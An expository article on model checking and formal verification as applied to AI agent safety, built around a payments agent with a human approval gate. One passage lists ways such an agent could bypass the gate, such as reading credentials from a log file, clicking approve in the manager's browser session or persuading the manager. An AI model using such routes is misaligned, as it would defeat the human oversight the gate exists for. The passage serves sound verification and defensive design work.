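# What Model Checking Can Establish About the Safety of AI Systems

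## What does a model checker prove?

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a mathematical model of a system has a precisely stated property. A program called a model checker works through every behaviour that the model allows. It reports success if the property always holds, and otherwise prints a counterexample, which is a run of the model that breaks the property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, J. P. Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France devised the method in the early 1980s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis report in *Model Checking* (2009), their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, that organisations from hardware vendors to government agencies had come to depend on the method.

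*Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) describes a case from NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Model checking exposed five unknown errors in one module of the spacecraft's controller. Testing missed a bug identical to one that model checking had found, and the bug caused a deadlock (processes waiting for each other forever) during a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth.

Language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as tool calls, now raise similar worries. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists an unauthorised financial transaction among the irreversible effects that an agent's plan can have. It also notes that a fluent plan may break an ordering rule, such as the rule that authentication must come before data access. It states the problem in the notation of model checking,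 as whether the plan π satisfies the formula φ.

That formula is the specification. It represents a requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world and usually state in ordinary language. A model checker works on a specification and a model, and has no access to the requirement or the running system.

### Models and runs

Baier and Katoen call their model a transition system. It has a set S of states, a subset I of initial states, a relation → that lists the possible steps from state to state, and a labelling L. Each step carries the name of an event. L gives the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "the light is green" or "x equals 0". For a computer program, a state records the values of all the variables and the place the program has reached.

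A run starts in an initial state and follows steps, either forever or until it reaches a state with no next step. A state is reachable if some run passes through it.

When several steps lead out of a state, the model does not specify which one comes next or how likely each is. (Probabilistic models, an extension, add the probabilities.) This nondeterminism lets a modeller represent parallel processes whose steps can occur in any order, or a human user whose actions nobody can predict. Similarly, a modeller who cannot describe how a language model chooses its next action can allow every action the surrounding software permits. Any property that holds for all runs then holds whichever actions the language model chooses.

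"M satisfies φ", written M ⊨ φ, means that φ is true of every run of M that starts in an initial state. A model can therefore satisfy neither φ nor its negation ¬φ, because φ may be true of some of these runs and false of others.

### Formulas about order in time

Ordinary propositional logic deals with facts at one moment. Temporal logic adds operators for order in time. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the variety this section mostly uses, the main ones are:

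- □p, "always p": p holds at every moment of the run.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later moment.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before it.
- p W q, "p weak until q": either p U q is true, or p holds for ever.

The last two differ only on runs where q never becomes true, and the difference matters for prohibitions. For example, a rule might say that no payment may happen before an approval. On a run where nobody ever approves or pays anything, the rule holds, and ¬pay W approve is true. But ¬pay U approve is false on the same run, because it also requires an eventual approval.

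An LTL formula describes one run at a time, so it can't express what remains possible from a given point. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds "for all futures" (A) and "for some future" (E). Clarke and colleagues give the example AG EF start, which means that from every reachable state, some continuation leads back to the start. G and F are other letters for □ and ◇. No LTL formula expresses this property. A rule that operators must always be able to reach a shutdown state has the same form.

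Computer scientists distinguish safety properties of runs (nothing bad happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction by treating a property P as a set of infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in P, so the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in P, so the good thing always remains possible.

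They also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every run that is in P or outside P̄, so that the runs in both P̄ and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L, and if it has none, all its continuations are outside P̄ and therefore in L. "Until", for example, is the intersection of weak until, which is a safety property, and "eventually q", which is a liveness property.

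"Safety" is a technical term here. The requirement that a patient eventually receives a drug is a liveness property, even if the patient's safety depends on it. The distinction matters in practice because a finite run can refute a safety property but not a liveness property. In a finite model, the counterexample to a liveness property is an initial sequence of steps followed by a loop that repeats forever.

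### A payments agent with an approval gate

For example, an AI agent might make payments through software with an approval gate. A model of this software has two bits, "request open" and "approved", both initially off, and three events. *Request* turns on "request open". *Approve* can occur only when a request is open, and it turns on "approved". *Pay* can occur only when both bits are on, and it turns off "request open" but leaves "approved" on.

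| State | Request open | Approved | Steps to another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (initial) | off | off | request → pending |
| Pending | on | off | approve → cleared |
| Cleared | on | on | pay → settled |
| Settled | off | on | request → cleared |

Neither a second *request* while one is open nor a second *approve* in the cleared state changes anything. The search starts at idle and follows every possible event. It reaches pending, then cleared, then settled. From settled, *request* leads back to cleared, which the search has already visited, so it stops, having found all four states.

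The specification is "no payment before some approval", or ¬pay W approve, read over the events of a run. A violating run must contain a *pay* with no earlier *approve*, so the checker starts at idle and follows every event except *approve*. It reaches only idle and pending, and *pay* is impossible in both. Checking these two states therefore proves that none of the model's infinitely many runs, of any length, violates the specification.

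If a programmer drops the approval condition, *pay* needs only an open request, and the model gains a *pay* step from pending back to idle. The search finds this step and prints the counterexample *request, pay*. The faulty model differs from the sound one only in this step. Both have the same four reachable states, so a list of reachable states would not have revealed the error.

The liveness property "every request is eventually followed by a payment" fails even in the sound model, because the model allows a run in which *request* repeats for ever and nobody approves. Modellers often exclude such runs with a fairness assumption. Under weak fairness, an event that stays continuously possible from some point on must happen again and again. The property holds if weak fairness is assumed for *approve* and *pay*, but the proof then relies on a person, the approver, never leaving a request waiting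 indefinitely.

### The search in general

The standard procedure for LTL, which Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper proposed in 1986, turns the question round and looks for a run that satisfies the negated formula. Baier and Katoen set it out as a chain of equivalences that ends in an intersection:

M ⊨ φ if and only if Traces(M) ∩ Words(¬φ) = ∅

Traces(M) is the set of label sequences that the runs of M produce, and Words(¬φ) is the set of all sequences that make φ false. The checker translates ¬φ into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite sequences and accepts those on which it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. It then runs the model and the automaton together, step by step, so each combined state pairs a model state with an automaton state. It searches these pairs for a path that the automaton accepts. Any such path is a counterexample, and φ holds if there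 is none.

The automaton for the payments rule needs two states, "watching" and "violated". In "watching", an *approve* ends the search along that run, because the run can no longer break the rule. A *pay* moves the automaton from "watching" to "violated", where it stays and accepts. In the sound model, the only reachable pairs of model and automaton states are idle with watching and pending with watching. In the faulty model, idle with violated is also reachable.

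The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and, at worst, exponentially with the length of the formula. Since formulas are short and models are enormous, the difficulty in practice comes from the size of the model.

### Too many states

A system of n parallel processes with m states each can have mⁿ joint states, which is known as the state explosion problem. Fifteen independent copies of the four-state payments agent have 4¹⁵ joint states, or about a billion. Baier and Katoen gave roughly that number in 2008 as the limit for tools that store states one by one. Clarke and colleagues note that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm avoids the problem in the worst case. Methods for reducing the problem rely on regularities in real systems.

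Symbolic model checking stores sets of states as formulas. If one bit in a hundred-bit system is called "approved", the formula "approved" represents the half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible states in which that bit is true. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan saw that binary decision diagrams, a compact form for such formulas, would make it possible to check far larger systems. The method was then used on examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised that to more than 10¹²⁰. But the gain depends on the system. For the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers, the diagram grows exponentially no matter how the variables are ordered.

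Partial order reduction limits how many orderings the checker explores when events do not affect each other. If two separate payments agents each open a request, the joint state afterwards is the same whichever went first, so the checker can often skip one of the two orders.

Abstraction merges states and leaves out detail. The abstract model must keep a counterpart for every step of the exact model and preserve the facts that the formula mentions. Every exact run then has a corresponding abstract run, so a formula that holds for all abstract runs also holds for all exact runs. But a formula can fail in the abstract model and still hold in the exact one. For example, if the "approved" bit is dropped from the sound payments model, *pay* appears possible straight after *request*. The checker then prints *request, pay*, the same sequence that exposed the faulty agent, but here it is spurious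 because it cannot occur in the exact model. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automatically replays each abstract counterexample on the exact model and, if the replay fails, restores some of the missing detail and checks again.

Bounded model checking gives up completeness for speed. It writes "there is a run of k steps that breaks the property" as one large propositional formula. For a property of the form □P, that formula is

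I(v₀) ∧ R(v₀,v₁) ∧ … ∧ R(vₖ₋₁,vₖ) ∧ (¬P(v₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(vₖ))

where I describes the initial states, R the possible steps and each v the bits of one state. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true, then looks for a solution, and any solution is a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements in which this method found a bug 37 steps deep in 69 seconds.

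If the solver finds no error, the result covers only runs of up to k steps. On the faulty payments agent, a check with k = 1 finds no error, while a check with k = 2 finds *request, pay*, so a report that a system "passed" bounded model checking means little unless it states the bound. A bounded check of □P becomes a full proof once k is large enough to reach every reachable state, which takes three steps in the payments model. For a large circuit, finding a large enough k is itself a hard computation, so users often treat bounded checking as a way to find bugs.

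### Testing and theorem proving

Testing runs the actual software on chosen inputs. It can find faults that no model contains, such as coding errors and defective chips, but it covers only a small share of the possible runs and so cannot show that errors are absent. Baier and Katoen give an example in which three processes share a variable x. One adds 1 if x is below 200, one subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and one resets x to 0 when it equals 200. The variable can still leave the range 0 to 200 that these checks appear to guarantee. When x is 200, the subtracting process can check that x is above 0, and the resetting process can then set x to 0 before the subtraction happens, which leaves x at −1. A test would reveal this error only if it produced that exact order of events, whereas a model checker tries every order and so finds the error however rare it is.

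Theorem proving constructs a logical argument, by hand or by program, which a proof checker can then verify step by step. It is older than model checking. Researchers proved programs correct by hand from the 1960s on, and Clarke and colleagues recall that this worked for small programs but did not scale to large ones. A failed proof attempt also gives little indication of whether the claim is false, whereas a failed model check comes with a counterexample. However, theorem proving applies more widely. A model checker can establish that the approval rule holds for one payments agent, or for five, but a claim about any number of agents, or about data with infinitely many values, generally needs an argument such as induction. A positive answer from a model checker also depends on the checker's own code, which may have bugs, so researchers have used theorem provers to verify parts of the more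 advanced model-checking algorithms.

Every positive result of model checking means that no run of the given model violates the given formula. A bounded check covers only runs of at most k steps, and a check with a fairness assumption covers only fair runs. A counterexample may expose a flaw in the design, but Baier and Katoen point out that the model may instead misdescribe the design, or the formula may misstate the requirement. The same two errors can affect a proof, which comes with no run that might reveal them. For example, the sound payments agent satisfies "no payment before some approval", but it also allows the run *request, approve, pay, request, pay*, in which one approval covers two payments.

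## When does a proof about a model hold for the real system?

The proof about the payments agent concerns two bits and three events, whereas the company that installs the agent cares about money leaving its bank account. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), stated what has to be true before a claim about software can settle a claim about the world:

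S, K ⊢ R

The relation S, K ⊢ R means that the requirement R follows logically from the specification S and domain knowledge K together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach a version of this relation as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

In the definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from the 1997 paper, a requirement describes the software's surroundings as the customer would like them to be, and domain knowledge describes them as they are, with or without the software. A specification also describes what is wanted, but a programmer can make it true by building the machine. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that a specification should contain enough information for the programmer to do this without knowing anything more about the surroundings. Whatever the programmer doesn't need to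 know about the surroundings therefore ends up in the domain knowledge, K, and somebody else has to check it.

Suppose the requirement for the payments agent is that no money leaves the account until the finance manager has approved a payment. S is the rule that the gate never performs *pay* before *approve*. K then needs at least these statements:

- The bank moves money only on an order that carries the company's credentials. There is no standing order, and no company card whose number the agent could type into a web shop.
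- Only the gate's *pay* step can use the credentials. The agent can't read them in a log file, and no clerk with online banking makes transfers because the agent's emails ask for them.
- *Approve* occurs only when the finance manager has decided to approve, and not when the agent clicks the button in the manager's open browser session.

R now follows. If money left the account, the bank received an order with the credentials, which means the gate performed *pay*. *Approve* therefore came earlier, which means the manager had approved a payment. The model checker proves only that *approve* comes before *pay*. If the agent finds the credentials in a log file, it can pay without using the gate, and then S is still true but R is false.

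*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds such statements into the design of a system for language-model agents. The agent runs in a sandbox called the Airlock and can interact with the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Each tool call must come with a proof that it respects an agreed contract, and the Airlock checks the proof before it runs the call. The parties have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the tools do, but not the agent. The guarantee therefore still holds if a malicious email hijacks the agent.

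One example is a travel contract that requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model with a fixed prompt produces the rating, and the parties agree in advance to treat it as true. The proof therefore covers the recorded rating. Judging whether a hotel rated 7 suits the family requires domain knowledge.

### Models that allow too much or too little

S has to be true of the running gate, but the checker has proved it only for a model. Whether the proof also holds for the gate depends on which runs the model contains. Let System be the set of the gate's real runs and Model the set of the model's runs, both described in terms of the same events, and let P be the set of runs that satisfy S.

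A model over-approximates the system if System ⊆ Model. A proof about the model then holds for the system, since Model ⊆ P gives System ⊆ P, but a counterexample may be spurious. The same applies to an abstract model, which over-approximates the exact model.

A model under-approximates the system if every run of the model is also a run of the system (Model ⊆ System). Every counterexample is then a real run. But a proof covers only the model's runs, and the system may violate the property on runs that the model leaves out.

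For example, suppose the gate sends the bank a transfer order and resends it if no confirmation arrives within thirty seconds. The bank ignores any order whose reference number it has seen before. The property is that each *pay* leads to at most one transfer.

One modeller leaves out the reference numbers and lets the bank either carry out or ignore any order. This model over-approximates the real system. The checker reports a run in which the bank makes the transfer, the confirmation gets lost, the gate resends the order and the bank makes a second transfer. The run is spurious, since the real bank would recognise the repeated reference number. But if the checker proves on the same model that no transfer comes before an approval, that property also holds for the real system.

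Another modeller keeps the reference numbers but leaves out lost confirmations, so the code for resending an order never runs in the model. This model under-approximates the real system, meaning that it leaves out some of the system's possible runs. If the checker finds a run in which the gate pays twice, the real gate can pay twice too. If it finds no such run, the real gate might still pay twice. For example, the resending code might create a new reference number, in which case the company would pay twice the first time a confirmation got lost.

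If a modeller leaves out both details, the model includes some runs that cannot happen in the system and omits others that can. Neither a proof nor a counterexample then carries over to the system without further argument. Many practical models are like this.

Over-approximation also protects only claims about all runs. The CTL property that operators can always reach a shutdown state says that certain runs exist, and the model's only path to shutdown might be one that the real system lacks. Claims about usefulness have the same form. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, bounds a system's behaviour from both sides:

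L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_max is the set of behaviours the system is allowed to produce, and L_min is the set it must be able to produce. A system that refuses every task would pass if we checked only L_max. An over-approximating model can prove that the system stays within L_max, but to establish L_min we have to show that the system itself can produce each required behaviour.

### Proving components separately

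The gate works together with other software, and a joint model of all the parts soon has too many states to search. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers check the parts one at a time. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M satisfies the guarantee G whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. The basic rule is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩

M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together, and "true" means that nothing is assumed. M₁ might be the gate and M₂ the service that shows requests to the finance manager. Engineers first prove that the gate pays only after the manager has clicked "approve", assuming the service never reports a click that didn't happen. They then prove that the service meets this assumption.

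A proof about interacting components can be circular if it assumes each component's guarantee to prove the other's. Suppose a buyer's agent will eventually pay if the seller's agent delivers, and the seller's agent will eventually deliver if the buyer's agent pays. Both statements can be true while each agent waits forever for the other, so they do not prove that either pays or delivers. For safety properties, a circular argument can be valid if each component keeps its guarantee at every step as long as the other has kept its own at all earlier steps, because then neither can be the first to fail. This reasoning does not work for "eventually", because there is no first moment at which a promise of eventual payment fails.

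Gopinath applies this kind of composition to teams of AI agents arranged in a hierarchy. Each component votes on proposed joint steps, and a parent component checks the votes and the conditions the parts must meet together. The proof checker Lean has verified a theorem that derives a property of the whole hierarchy from proofs about its parts. To apply the theorem to a running system, engineers would still have to prove that the distributed software and its effects outside the computer correspond to the model.

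Assumptions can also contradict each other. The statement "if A, then G" is true of every run on which any of the assumptions A is false. If the assumptions contradict each other, they are never all true, so the checker will prove any property G. For example, a modeller might assume that a request arrives every midnight, that the manager answers each request within an hour, and that the manager never answers at night. No run meets all three conditions, so the checker would prove both that the agent never pays without approval and that it always does. Zave and Jackson therefore ask for a proof that the specification S and the domain knowledge K are consistent.

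A mistake in the model can have the same effect. If a typing error makes *approve* impossible, the gate never pays, and the approval rule holds vacuously. A simple safeguard is to use the checker to try to prove that no payment ever happens. This proof should fail and produce a run that includes a payment. If it succeeds, the proof of the approval rule gives no information about payments.

### What modellers take for granted

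Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes cases in which something happened that a system's designers had left out of their model. None of these systems had a correctness proof, but a proof based on the designers' models would not have exposed the problems.

Some assumptions concern the environment. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

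Other assumptions concern users and attackers. In another American false alarm, an operator loaded a training tape with a simulated Soviet attack onto a spare computer, which took over automatically when the main one had a problem. Smith points out that little can be proved about human behaviour, so a system is easier to verify if people cannot intervene, but at Thule people prevented the disaster. Models of attackers involve a similar choice. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the usual attacker, who controls the whole network but, in traditional models, can never decrypt a message without the key. For the payments agent, the modeller assumes that the manager reads requests before approving them, and that the agent can't talk the manager into approving a bad one.

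Hardware and timing are another source of error. A faulty chip in an American warning system put random digits into the count of missiles sighted. Smith also saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because the designers had assumed that vehicles would cross faster.

The model's state description may omit something that matters. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often miss bicycles, which contain too little of it, so the controller cannot distinguish a road with a waiting cyclist from an empty one. The payments model has a similar gap because its "approved" bit records neither an amount nor a payee. If the manager approves 50 euros and the agent pays 50,000, the model includes only the events *approve* and *pay*, in the right order.

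Finally, the checking tool may report success when it should not, as happened with one of the verified systems below.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. The developers had written machine-checked proofs about the running code as well as the design. Most of these proofs used theorem proving, but their results depend on assumptions just as a model checker's do. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. None was in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although the team spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

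Eleven bugs affected the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's programmers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when it returned only part. Verdi also deleted its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar ran an algorithm designed for a reliable network over a connection that can lose or duplicate packets. The proof's model under-approximated the real network by leaving out duplicate packets, which could overwrite a new value with an old one.

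One of the eleven occurred in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. When a replica had missed more than 500,000 requests, the server that tried to bring it up to date ran out of stack memory, which the proofs did not cover. Nine of the shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's developers had set out to prove only safety properties, which a server can satisfy even if it stops responding.

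Two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers did not accept that this was a bug, because they understood the specification never to have included that protection. In a Chapar test program, a check tested whether a post was non-empty, but it ran only when the post's text was "Uploaded", so it could never fail. The programmer should have tested the photo that belonged to the post.

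The remaining three were in the verification tools. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool misread the output and reported any program as verified, even one that asserted "false". This could easily happen because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash on startup.

The team also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were prototypes with far fewer features. Still, the verified systems had no protocol bugs, which is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered. A verified component can violate its specification only if an error in the specification or the verifier hides a programming error. IronFleet,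 which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw that affected nearly every device with Wi-Fi. The security protocol WPA2 starts with a "four-way handshake", four messages through which a device and an access point agree on a fresh encryption key. The handshake had been formally analysed in 2005 by He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell, who argued that the key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity (Green, *Falling through the KRACKs*, 2017). The encryption protocol that uses the key also had a security proof (Vanhoef, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, 2017).

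Cremers and colleagues explain how the attack works. When the device receives message 3, it installs the key, sets a packet counter to zero and replies with message 4. The counter gives each encrypted packet its own number, and the encryption is secure only if no number occurs twice with the same key. An attacker between the device and the access point blocks message 4. Because the access point receives no reply, it sends message 3 again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter, so later packets reuse earlier numbers. The attacker can then decrypt traffic and, with one of the three encryption options, forge packets in both directions. Green adds that on Android 6, the repeated message made the device install a key of all zeros.

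The attack contradicts neither proof. The key stays secret, and nobody impersonates anyone during the handshake. But the 2005 model had no step for installing a key, so it had no run in which a device installs the same key twice. In assume-guarantee terms, the encryption proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat, and nobody had proved that the rest of the protocol guaranteed this.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, who found the flaw, proposed fixes and argued informally that they would work. The IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different fix. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens published new variants of the attack that bypassed both their own fixes and the IEEE's. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to contain the attacks. It includes key installation, repeated messages, a power-saving sleep mode and an attacker who can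 exploit repeated packet numbers. Without fixes, the model exhibits the attacks. After adding certain fixes that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, the team proved that in the model the keys stay secret and the handshake confirms identities. The proof covers the protocol's design, but a manufacturer's code may depart from that design.

### A dispute about what verification can mean

Smith wrote his paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He asked whether people could sleep more easily if somebody had proved every program in an automatic missile-launch system correct, and answered no. A program works in terms of a model, and a model has to leave things out, or nobody could compute with it. But actions take place in the whole world, as when a medical system injects a drug into an actual body. Program verification grew out of logicians' precise theory of how descriptions relate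 to models. Smith argued that no theory exists of how models relate to the world, so the technique should not be called verification. In a commentary, Ladkin calls this conclusion drastic.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that algorithms are suitable for proof because they are logical structures, but that programs are not, because they are causal models of those structures. He held that a completely reliable and general method for guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

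A group of critics replied in the same journal with *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter accusing Fetzer of misrepresenting the field as aiming at an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies more generally that all applied mathematics is about models. Newton's laws, for example, are accurate enough to land people on the moon, although they fail for electrons and black holes. Paulson, who works on theorem provers, thinks that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Even the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full functional proof, test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover and the kernel's timing.

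This reply to Fetzer seems right. His argument would count equally against calculating the load on a bridge, and few people would give that up. Paulson also writes that the evidence suggests bugs do not turn up in verified code. Verdi's stack overflow is a partial exception. It crashed code generated from a verified source, but it didn't violate any property that anyone had proved.

Smith's objection is harder to answer, because engineers who calculate loads can measure how far a model is off and add a margin, which verifiers often cannot do. A bridge slightly heavier than its model usually sags only slightly more. Paulson himself explains why software differs. A short test drive tells a driver a good deal about how a car will behave elsewhere, but a computer is like a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. In the Wi-Fi case, a single repeated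 message undid the encryption. Because a small error in a model of software can have effects of any size, each modelling assumption needs its own check.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote in a later column, which the blogger egdaylight quotes, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Smith had made a related point with an example in which the people want peace, and the president takes this to mean a strong defence. The defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, whose designers ask for systems to monitor radar. Eventually, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. Smith asked whose intention counts if a correct program is one that does what was intended.

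## How does a safety requirement become a formula, and what can be lost?

A company's rule that "a person must approve every payment" is a requirement. To turn it into a specification, someone has to decide exactly what the rule means. Whether a system complies is a separate question. The payment gate may violate a formula that captures the company's intention perfectly, or satisfy a formula that the company never wanted.

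### Three readings of one rule

The sentence leaves unclear whether one approval can cover several payments and whether the approval has to name the payment. The table gives three readings and uses one more temporal operator, ○, where ○p means that p holds at the next moment of the run.

| Reading | Formula | Payments model |
|---|---|---|
| Some approval precedes the first payment | ¬pay W approve | satisfies it |
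| Each payment needs a new approval | (¬pay W approve) ∧ □(pay → ○(¬pay W approve)) | violates it |
| The approval names the same amount and payee | for every amount a and payee b: (¬pay(a,b) W approve(a,b)) ∧ □(pay(a,b) → ○(¬pay(a,b) W approve(a,b))) | has no amounts or payees |

The payments model violates the "new approval" formula on the run *request, approve, pay, request, pay*. After the first *pay*, the formula forbids another *pay* until another *approve* has happened, and this run has no second *approve*. If *pay* also turns off the "approved" bit, every payment leads back to idle, and the model satisfies both "some approval" and "new approval".

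The "matching approval" formula cannot be evaluated on this model until a modeller adds amounts and payees. The gate must then store what the manager approved, which multiplies the number of states.

The three readings don't simply get stricter. Suppose the manager approves two invoices on Monday and the agent pays both on Tuesday. "New approval" forbids the second payment because no approval came between the two payments. "Matching approval" allows it if the invoices differ in amount or payee. If they don't, the model also needs invoice numbers. Another solution would be to require that there are never more payments than approvals, but LTL cannot express this because it takes an unbounded count.

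The fidelity of a specification is how well it captures the requirement. A specification is too weak if it permits runs that the requirement forbids, and too strong if it forbids runs that the requirement permits. The "new approval" specification can be both, because it lets the agent pay 50,000 euros on an approval for 50 euros and also blocks the Monday batch. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) defines its task as finding *a* faithful translation rather than *the* faithful translation, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

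Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, gives a name to the harm that a wrong reading can do. The paper describes the Formal Context Protocol, a procedure for checking AI-written hardware, text, agents and code against the original request. It calls a reading "gold" if its assumptions A\* and its property φ\* capture what the author of the request meant. A checking process gives false assurance about a system M and a requirement r if it certifies that M meets r although

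M ⊭ (A\* ⇒ φ\*)

If the company meant "new approval" and an auditor certifies the original gate because "some approval" was proved, the assurance is false even though the proof is correct. In ordinary work nobody has a reading known to be correct to compare with, so only experiments can measure how often this happens.

Shashank lists eight ways a proof can falsely certify a requirement, including a wrong reading, vacuous results and faulty tools. Some begin in the request, which may leave an output undetermined or contradict itself. In one example, a shop wants free shipping on orders of $50 or more and also wants the total never to fall when a customer adds items. At the shop's prices, a cart of $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while a cart of $50.00 costs $50.00, so no program can satisfy both rules. Three language models detected the conflict, resolved it in three different ways, and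 wrote between 134 and 745 tests each. Every program passed its own tests but broke one of the shop's rules.

### Requirements that resist formulas

A formula needs facts that are either true or false at each moment of a run, and some requirements don't supply them. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that a requirement need not be computable, and that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether a result meets it. The terms in a requirement can cause this problem for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

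Vague terms, such as "large payment" or "promptly", have a scale but no cutoff. Choosing a cutoff, say 10,000 euros for a large payment, makes the formula exact but can lose part of what the requirement meant. An agent could split a payment of 12,000 euros into two of 6,000, and neither would count as large.

"Effectively overseen" refers to human understanding. A model can record that the manager opened the request, kept it on the screen for thirty seconds and clicked "approve", but the manager can do all of this without understanding the request. A lower cutoff or a longer delay doesn't help, because the recorded events are only signs of understanding, and they may be poor ones. Tan cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and novices rely too much on automation and that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors.

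People do not even agree on what to measure for "harmless". One could count injuries, euros lost or complaints, but an agent that talks a lonely user out of seeing a doctor might not raise any of these counts for years. Choosing one count imposes an answer to a dispute about values, and a proof about that count depends on that answer. Legal duties often contain terms of all three kinds.

Engineers can still formalize part of such a requirement. For example, "the agent never sends customer data to an outside address" is a checkable part of "harmless", though proving it does not prove that the agent is harmless. Engineers can also leave the judgement to someone else and reason about the result. Shashank has two labellers independently mark each sentence of a text with labels such as "states a feature". The checker then tests rules about the labels, and its verdict is exact relative to those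 labels. In an early trial, the checker constructed an email that obeyed every rule but had sales claims inside the closing lines. The specification had not ruled this out, although no real email looks like that.

Finally, a requirement can be left for a person to judge. Tan tried dividing the work between automatic checks and engineers in the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks, so the workflow accepted it. The computed stresses also looked favourable, but the evidence that the numerical method had settled on a stable answer was too weak, so the workflow left engineers to decide on the stress criteria instead of recording a pass.

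### Language models as translators

Writing formal specifications takes time and rare skills, so it is very tempting to let a language model do it. *Planetarium* (2024) was an early test of translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems to a program that solves them. In that test, 94.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions were valid and looked correct, but only 24.8% were correct. Dantas and colleagues report a range of 24.8% to 34.2% on this benchmark. The problems came from three toy domains, such as stacking blocks, and the models are long out of date.

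Newer models still produce translations that are valid but incorrect. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into the language of the proof checker Lean. A translation compiles if it is well formed, but Lean cannot confirm that it means the same as the textbook statement. To check that, the team required two language models to grade the translation at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of another system's translations, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

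The best of the eight systems was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could consult Lean as it worked. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled and 57.7% also passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed that test, and confirmed 54 as real errors. One of these concerned a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses, and therefore contains the identity matrix. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library defines its inverse as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity.

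Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were statements that failed the test of whether they kept the intended meaning. A model that revises a formula until the tool reports no errors may end up with a formula that makes a different claim from the one intended.

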